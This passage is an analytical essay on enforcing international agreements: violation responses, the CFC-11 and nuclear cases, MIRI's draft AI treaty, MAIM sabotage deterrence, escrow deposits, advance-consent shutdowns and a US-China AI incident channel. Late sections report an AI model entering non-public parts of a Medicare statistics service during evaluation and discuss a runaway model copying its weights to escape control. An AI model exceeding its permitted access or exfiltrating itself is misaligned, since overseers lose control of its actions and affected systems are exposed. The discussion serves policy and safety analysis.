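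They want experts to start this work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification specialists. Vaynman's research supports starting early. She finds that rivals often reach agreements when political upheaval makes each less sure of the other's intentions, because a state that had expected only cheating begins to think cooperation might be worth the risk. Three months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere. Such openings are hard to predict and may not last long enough for engineers to invent an inspection system.

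## What happens after a violation is found

An inspection system can be ready in time and still fail because nobody acts on what the inspectors find. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He warned that even if detection were certain, it would not deter a country that expected to discourage, avoid or tolerate the response.

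A rough calculation shows how much depends on the response. On average, cheating pays when

G > d × r × L,

where G is the gain from cheating, d is the chance that others detect it, r is the chance that they then punish it, and L is what the punishment costs the cheater. Suppose G is 10, L is 40, d is 90 per cent and r is 20 per cent. The expected loss is 7.2, so cheating pays. Perfect inspectors would raise the loss only to 8. If the chance of punishment rose to 50 per cent instead, the loss would be 18 and cheating would be a bad bet. AI that improves monitoring mostly raises d.

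*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains several reasons Iklé doubted that violators would be punished. People around the world soon forget a violation. The injured government may not want to jeopardize other plans that involve the violator. Sanctions also work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. If the injured side only rearms to where it would have been without the agreement, the violator has little to lose. Iklé described the violator's view of such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought that deterrence required governments to show in advance that they would pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

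Roberts adds that responding to a violation is also harder when a treaty has many members, because the violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's weapons. Governments may also distrust the accuser. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan and then failed to persuade critics that weapons work had taken place there.

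### Help or punishment

The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were more optimistic. In *On Compliance* (1993) they argued that states usually want to keep their treaties, because they negotiated the terms to suit themselves and because breaking promises damages their standing. They thought most breaches happen because the rules are ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to carry them out, or change takes time. Their remedy was to make states' behaviour visible, ask for explanations, settle disagreements about the rules and help states that are struggling. Formal sanctions are costly and governments rarely use them.

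George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a good compliance record may only mean that treaties require very little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway. Suppose that, without a treaty, each country would run 100 dangerous experiments a year. A treaty with a limit of 95 that every country obeys reduces the average by five. A treaty with a limit of ten reduces it by 72, even if a fifth of the countries ignore the limit. The second treaty has a worse compliance record but prevents far more experiments. Its members also have more to gain by cheating, so Downs and his colleagues expected deep agreements to need stronger enforcement. Their argument fits Barrett's finding that treaties without an enforcer tend to be small or shallow.

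Both sides could be right about different violations. Help is useful to a government that cannot control its factories, but much less useful to one that has decided it needs a bomb.

### How the ozone treaty dealt with CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The ozone treaty required all its members to stop producing it by 2010, with a few small exemptions. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, which meant someone had to be making it illegally. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes of that increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not place the rest, because few other industrial regions had monitoring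 stations close enough.

Within weeks of the first study, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials then inspected more than 1,000 companies and shut down illegal production sites. In 2020 a court jailed the owner of an insulation company for ten months. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level.

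The treaty's fund had promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories and was still paying it to phase out the chemicals that replaced them. This money gave China a reason to stay on good terms with the other members, and gave them an occasion to ask for better monitoring. The treaty's trade restrictions were aimed mainly at non-members, and nobody used them against China. Both the money and the trade rules were already in place while illegal production grew. Publicity and policing were new in 2018, so they probably made the difference.

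This case is good evidence for the Chayes view. Nobody produced evidence that the central government had ordered the production, and exposure was enough to make the government act. But it was an easy test, because Beijing gained almost nothing from a few illegal foam factories. The government also used coercion against the factory owners, even though no other state coerced China.

### North Korea, Iran and Syria

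North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 it told inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, but their samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice, but it suspended its departure with one day left. Under a deal in 1994 it froze its reactor in return for fuel and the promise of new power stations. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in that decision.

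The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty, claiming that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea endured them and has tested five more bombs since. It also discouraged a military response, because millions of South Koreans live within range of its artillery and an attack would have been very dangerous.

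Inspectors began investigating Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2003, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and more inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the nuclear limits. From 2019 Iran exceeded them step by step. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed nuclear sites nine days later. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September. War resumed in 2026 and was still in the news that autumn.

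Sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate, which supports the argument made by Downs and his colleagues. The American withdrawal suggests that a state has little reason to comply if it expects punishment either way. Force also damaged the monitoring. Before the June strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation and inspectors could no longer confirm where the material was.

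In Syria the threat of force achieved more at first. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, but it did not declare everything. In 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN-backed investigators blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. After the government fell in December 2024, the convention's inspectors suspected that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

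In all three cases somebody detected the violation, and better evidence would not have changed Russia's vote. The response depended on whether the violator could retaliate, who protected it and how badly it wanted the weapons.

### A treaty for AI with force behind it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that superintelligent AI could escape human control, have tried to settle the response to violations in advance. Their draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

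A member that suspects another of a violation must tell it. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, can ask for more information or call for an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of that call. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

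Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But in an emergency a member could skip those steps and strike on its own judgement, and the council would review the strike afterwards. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Members would also promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, even one on their own territory.

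The inspection rule looks weak because it requires the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The other country would then have to choose between doing nothing and taking much harsher steps. The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, since a government under attack may decide that the strike was disproportionate. The draft also allows strikes on countries outside the treaty, which would never have made that promise. The stated justification is self-defence, but many lawyers reject a right to attack before a threat is imminent.

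Scher and colleagues are explicit about force because they think the agreement would not work without it. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. If they are right that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a single holdout would defeat a purely voluntary ban, so there is a strong case for some means of enforcement. People who think the danger is smaller or further off have much less reason to accept the risk of war.

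### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal does not depend on a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival use it to gain permanent dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

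Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating responses. A state would start by spying on the developer. It could then secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed badly, or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply would come next, followed by missiles and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. To keep a conflict from spreading, the researchers want rivals to make the ladder clear to each other and build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI that reports only whether a site is building a forbidden model, so that states do not sabotage ordinary services by mistake. They think the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to let the inspectors in.

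The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not persuade Iran to stop. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium. An AI developer with backup copies of its model might recover from sabotage faster.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states will not sit idle, but doubts that the threats would deter. It is unclear which step in AI development should trigger an attack, or whether sabotage could hold a rival back. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that the scheme depends on each side seeing the other's progress. A state may miss signs of danger and fail to act in time, or misread the signs and attack a harmless project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat works only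 if rivals share some beliefs, above all that pushing ahead is likely to provoke sabotage. It also expects the arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find.

Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on coercion without coercive authority. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, so stabilising that impulse is better than ignoring it. This is a fair reply to someone who hopes that rivals will stay passive, but it is less convincing on the problem of visibility, because the temptation to attack is most dangerous when states cannot see each other's projects clearly.

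### The White House accord

The American government has so far been much gentler with its own companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The one-page accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

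The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
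| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

The arrangement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but the question is reasonable when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

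The companies could meet every deadline without changing how they build AI. Hiring an auditor costs very little for firms of this size, so if Downs and his colleagues are right, perfect compliance would be almost no evidence that the accord makes anyone safer. A better test will come when an auditor finds something serious and the remedy would delay a profitable model. The accord does not specify what happens then. Publicity could still have some effect, as it did with CFC-11, but only if somebody publishes the finding. Ordinary law could also help enforce the promises. A 2025 California law, for instance, provided for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety rules.

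### Faster answers and agreed judges

AI could make some violations much shorter by helping to detect them earlier. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, but the first study reporting the rise appeared in 2018. At 13,000 extra tonnes a year, five years of illegal production released about 65,000 tonnes. Software that compared every new air sample with wind data and reported production might have detected the rise within a year or two, though it would still have needed monitoring stations in the right places.

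Investigations of AI companies could speed up in the same way. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to search its data for possible violations. People would then review what the agents found and question the staff. A trusted outside agent seems safer, because a company that wanted to cheat could tamper with its own agents.

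Faster attribution helps most when the accused government is willing to act once it knows, or when others are willing to act and lack only proof. The attribution also has to convince people. Iklé thought that evidence must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", as Roberts notes, and a finding by one government's secret model would be neither. Rivals would do better to agree beforehand on the data, the models and who checks the result.

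The parties could also agree in advance, through an arbitration clause, that a panel will decide whether someone broke the rules. An AI could assemble the records, identify the relevant terms and draft a provisional ruling within hours, and human arbitrators would hear appeals. This would help with the ambiguous cases that the Chayeses thought were common, such as disputes over whether ten linked data centres are carrying out one training run.

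Arbitration also depends on continued consent. The World Trade Organization has no police, but it can authorise a country that wins a case to raise tariffs on the loser. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Since then, a losing country has been able to hold up a ruling by appealing it, because the body cannot hear the case. An AI panel would fail in the same way if one member country could refuse to approve the next version of the model.

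### Deposits that a violator loses

With a deposit, nobody has to decide on a punishment later. Each member pays money into escrow, where a neutral party holds it under agreed conditions. The member gets it back when the agreement ends, or loses it if the arbitrators find a breach. This raises r in the earlier formula to nearly 100 per cent, and so answers Iklé's question directly.

The deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the chance of detection is 80 per cent, the deposit must exceed $12.5 billion. Honest members could also lose it by mistake. A 1 per cent chance of a false finding each year would cost each of them about $125 million a year on average. If AI raised detection to 95 per cent and cut false findings to 0.1 per cent, the deposit could fall to about $10.5 billion and the cost of mistakes to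 about $10.5 million. More accurate inspection therefore makes an agreed penalty much easier to accept.

Somebody still has to hold the money. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine, and other governments will remember this when a rival proposes a bank for their deposits. The money could be split among several countries, though each additional holder is another party that might refuse to release it. A forfeited deposit would be better spent on something neutral, such as vaccines, than given to the other members, because they would then profit from accusing each other.

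Deposits suit companies better than states. A company that can lose $5 billion will think hard before starting a secret training run. A government that expects lasting dominance from superintelligence would probably give up any sum it could afford to deposit, as North Korea accepted decades of sanctions. A deposit also stops deterring a violator once all of it is lost, so it deters for longer if it is forfeited in instalments. The money must stay locked for some time after a member leaves, or a state could give notice, collect its deposit and then do what the agreement forbade.

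### Whether a penalty accepted in advance is coercive

Suppose a woman who wants to stop smoking gives a friend $1,000 and tells him to keep it if she starts again. The prospect of losing the money puts pressure on her, and by Nozick's test it works like a threat, because if she smokes she ends up poorer than she otherwise would. But she asked for the threat, and her friend has no power over her beyond the $1,000.

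A deposit scheme between states is similar if states join freely. The invitation to join is an offer, since a state that declines is no worse off. Once a state has joined, the arbitrators have a recognised power to punish it, which is a limited form of coercive authority. The only punishment they can impose is to keep the deposit. They need no police or soldiers because they already hold the money, and they have no power over anyone who did not sign.

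MIRI's draft goes well beyond this. A member that accepted it would be agreeing in advance to missile strikes on its own data centres, so the coercion would at least rest on consent. An outsider would face the same strikes without having agreed to them. This would be ordinary coercion, and only the size of the danger could justify it.

Consent also counts for less when it was given under pressure. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted its inspectors while American warships waited off its coast. A small country that deposited money because its largest trading partner insisted would have consented under similar but milder pressure.

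## When threats move faster than agreement

MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused government five days to explain itself. That is fast for diplomacy, but a computer worm can cross the world in minutes. A response arrives in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm,

counting from the moment the threat begins. Asking for consent adds to the time to decide, because nobody can act until the people who must agree have agreed.

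AI can make detection much faster by reading network logs or test results as they arrive. It can also speed up action when software can carry it out, such as blocking a network address, but it can do much less to speed up a clinical trial or a convoy of trucks. Decisions are harder to speed up. An AI can set out a minister's options in seconds, but she still has to understand them and consult her colleagues.

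Attackers also use AI, which leaves less time before serious harm. Suppose a company needs 60 minutes to detect a break-in, 30 to decide what to do and 30 to act, while the attacker needs 150 minutes to cause serious harm. The company has 30 minutes to spare. If AI makes detection, action and the attack ten times faster, the company needs 6 + 30 + 3 = 39 minutes but has only 15. Although its tools have improved as much as the attacker's, it can no longer stop the attack in time because its managers still take 30 minutes to decide.

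### Malware

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had released a patch for six months earlier. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet. It infected at least 75,000 computers. Its traffic alone shut down cash machines and disrupted flights, although the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything.

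Most attackers move more slowly than Slammer because they have to find their way around a network. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they break into to a second one. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. These figures include criminals who did not use AI. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, at times making several requests a second. A security team that needs half an hour to agree to disconnect a server is now too slow to stop the average criminal from reaching a second computer, and AI agents will probably make attackers faster still.

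### Missile warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less. Officers need much of that time to check the warning and brief the president. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond.

AI could check the warning against other sensors more quickly, but the minutes saved would not prevent the harm, since neither country can stop a large attack in flight. The president would be deciding whether to launch his country's missiles before the incoming ones destroyed them. A country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait for the facts, so it does not have to decide before the missiles land.

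### Epidemics

An epidemic allows more time, but delay is very costly while it is growing. If infections double every three days, a 30-day delay allows ten doublings:

2^(30/3) = 2^10 = 1,024.

Lorenzo Pellis and colleagues estimated that Covid cases were doubling about every three days in many European countries before governments imposed restrictions. At that rate, an outbreak of 100 infections would grow to about 100,000 while officials argued for a month.

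In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for its first authorisation within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting the 100-day goal would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths.

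AI that designs vaccines would not by itself make them available much sooner. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. Most of the time after that went on trials, manufacturing and regulatory review. Governments can shorten these by approving trial plans in advance and paying factories to stay ready.

Even a vaccine ready within 100 days would come too late if nobody slowed the epidemic. If infections doubled every three days, a single infection would in theory become more than ten billion in 100 days, so the virus would run out of people to infect before the vaccine arrived. If masks, air filters and testing stretched the doubling time to ten days, infections would grow only about a thousandfold over the same period.

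### A runaway AI system

There is little evidence on how fast a runaway AI could cause serious harm. Models have reached real systems during tests, but nobody has had to contain one that was spreading on its own. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions one incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

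Developers can at least calculate how long a model would take to copy itself. If its weights fill one terabyte, a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move them in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing data to a thousandth of that speed, the copy takes more than nine days. The limit slows the copy even if no one has noticed a problem. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

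Once copied, a stolen or escaped model still needs computers to run on, and somebody might notice their electricity use or the bill. Serious harm might come days or months after the copying. That estimate could be far too long if many copies escaped at once or if the model had prepared a hiding place in advance.

### Permission given in advance

People can avoid having to decide during an emergency through advance consent, which is permission given beforehand for a specified response to start automatically.

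The easiest case is a response on one's own network. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed limiting how often a computer may contact machines it has not contacted recently, for example to once a second. Ordinary users would rarely notice. Early in the spread of the Slammer worm, an infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. If every network had enforced Williamson's limit, the worm would have spread about 4,000 times more slowly, doubling about every nine hours instead of every 8.5 seconds, and engineers would have had time to respond. The limit would do less against an AI agent that logs in slowly with stolen passwords, so a company might also let software disconnect any account that suddenly copies large amounts of data.

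Agreed triggers can also release money or supplies, but they have to be well designed. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme, which began in 2017, could pay out only once an outbreak was at least 12 weeks old and had killed enough people in more than one country. If cases doubled every three days, they would double 28 times in 12 weeks. The scheme paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because hardly anyone died across the border. It paid about $196 million for Covid in April 2020, when there were already more than two million confirmed cases worldwide.

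A trigger based on a forecast can be much faster. In July 2020 the United Nations released money to families in Bangladesh when forecasts predicted severe floods, and many families received it before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these families were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. For a pandemic, the trigger might be laboratory confirmation that a new virus is spreading between people, with the first payment due within a day.

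Emergency shutdown clauses already exist in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell steeply within minutes while trading programs sold to one another. One exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, a possibility traders had accepted when they joined. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, according to the official investigation.

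An AI developer could accept a similar clause in its contract with a cloud company. If a model tried to copy its weights to an unapproved address, the cloud company's software would cut the connection and suspend the model for an hour while people investigated. But the clause would cover only computers whose owners had agreed to it, and a copy on any other computer would keep running.

### Who can withdraw consent

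Whoever gave the permission should be able to withdraw it, but not instantly. If one administrator could cancel automatic isolation immediately, an attacker who stole her password could do so before attacking. A notice period of a few days and a second signature would prevent this. In an agreement between states, the notice period has to be longer than a cheating state would need to do what the clause is meant to prevent. Permissions should also expire unless renewed, so that a government does not remain bound by a decision its predecessors made about much weaker AI.

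A hospital needs to be able to stop a response that has already begun and reconnect its own network when a patient's life depends on it. Two senior staff could hold that power. If the hospital cannot stop the response, it has given somebody else limited coercive authority over itself, as a state does when it joins a deposit scheme.

People who never agreed to these arrangements also rely on the systems involved. An ambulance crew may lose access to patients' records when a hospital disconnects. A suspended AI model may have thousands of business customers, some of them doing urgent work. The parties to an agreement can keep emergency services connected, warn customers about the clause and compensate them for mistakes, but they cannot consent for everyone affected. A response that mainly affects outsiders needs a law, or at least some public authority, behind it, even if the parties signed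 willingly.

### False alarms and escalation

The usual objection to automatic responses is that the alarm may be false. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. A system with advance permission to retaliate could have started a nuclear war.

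Even purely defensive automatic actions can alarm a rival. Suppose a country's software detects an intrusion and disconnects its military satellites from the ground network. The rival may see this as preparation for war and put its own forces on alert. The first country's AI could then report the alert as further evidence of an attack, even if every system is working as intended.

Supporters of advance consent reply that the permitted actions should be narrow and reversible. An American false alarm in June 1980 shows how this helps. A faulty computer chip made warning screens show incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane took off in Hawaii. Officers found nothing on the satellites or radars themselves, so the crews switched off their engines. These steps would have saved a few minutes if the attack had been real, and they could all be undone.

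How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a hospital group faces a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost $100 million, and automatic isolation would prevent it. The protection is worth $2 million a year, so if each false alarm costs $50,000, the group could accept up to 40 a year. Even one false alarm a century would be far too many for a system that automatically launches nuclear retaliation.

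Engineers can also be wrong about what is reversible. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers who had accepted automatic updates because new threats spread quickly. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Trying each response on a few machines first would catch many such mistakes but would delay protection for the rest.

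If a hospital's software disconnects the whole network whenever it detects something suspicious, an attacker can take the hospital offline by setting off the alarm on purpose, without breaking into anything important. Isolating only the affected machines would reduce this danger.

### The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

A new channel between the United States and China is meant mainly to reduce the danger of misunderstanding. If an American model went out of control and broke into Chinese networks, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message could give them a reason not to retaliate. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, notes that Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, after a crisis in which Soviet diplomats in Washington had to send messages home by telegraph runner.

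The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which promised another exchange no later than November. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

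Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would qualify or what notice it would give. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that a Chinese official involved in the negotiations said time had been very short and the details would have to wait until November. The commentary also lists what the two sides still had to settle, including what counts as a severe loss of control, how soon a government must report it and what happens if it doesn't.

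US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the November talks to cover sharing testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical discussions had taken place but he had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

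Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the two countries' 2024 statement on human control, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). By early December, neither government had announced any result from a separate session of the AI dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

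EconoTimes notes that the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. An incident in 1995 shows why this matters. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. An alert about AI would similarly have to reach whoever is monitoring the affected networks, at any hour.

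No single American institution is clearly responsible for testing advanced models or for negotiating with rivals about the risks those models pose, and responsibility in China is also divided, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes lead agencies on each side. These agencies would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards.

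Clear triggers would make the channel faster, because a duty officer could send an alert without asking a minister whether the incident was serious enough. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if everyone knows what counts as an incident and who holds the data that would reveal it. A rule might require a report within an hour whenever a model enters a foreign computer system without permission. OpenAI's Medicare incident would have required a report under that rule if the system had been Chinese, but only OpenAI could have started the one-hour countdown, and only after noticing the intrusion.

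The channel is voluntary. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it has no means of verification or enforcement, and regards it as a way to build confidence, not as arms control. A government can therefore keep quiet about an accident, but if one of its models has escaped, it has a selfish reason to call, because it does not want its rival to mistake the escape for an attack.

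### Which threats leave enough time

Advance consent works best against malware on networks whose owners have given that consent. The defensive software can isolate a machine within seconds, a mistake mostly harms the owner, and an engineer can usually reconnect the machine. Isolation software must already be running on most vulnerable machines to stop a worm as fast as Slammer, and patching those machines beforehand is better still.

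Advance agreement can also help a great deal with epidemics, where governments often lose weeks to negotiation. They can agree now on what evidence will trigger funding, vaccine trials and the release of stockpiled masks. The physical work will still take months, so they also need clean indoor air and enough protective equipment to slow the virus during that time. If an attacker released a very contagious pathogen in many cities at once, most of the protection would have to be in place already.

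Agreed shutdowns could contain a runaway AI that is still on its developer's computers or on a cloud service that has accepted the clause, but they could do little about copies on machines that nobody can find. Until there is better evidence about how fast such a system would spread, it is safer to assume that it must be contained before it gets out, through limits on outgoing data and tests before release.

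Nobody should consent to nuclear retaliation in advance, because it cannot be reversed and would not save the people hit by the first missiles. Rivals can instead keep fewer missiles ready to launch on warning and rely on forces that would survive an attack, so that a president who receives an alarm can wait to find out whether it is false.
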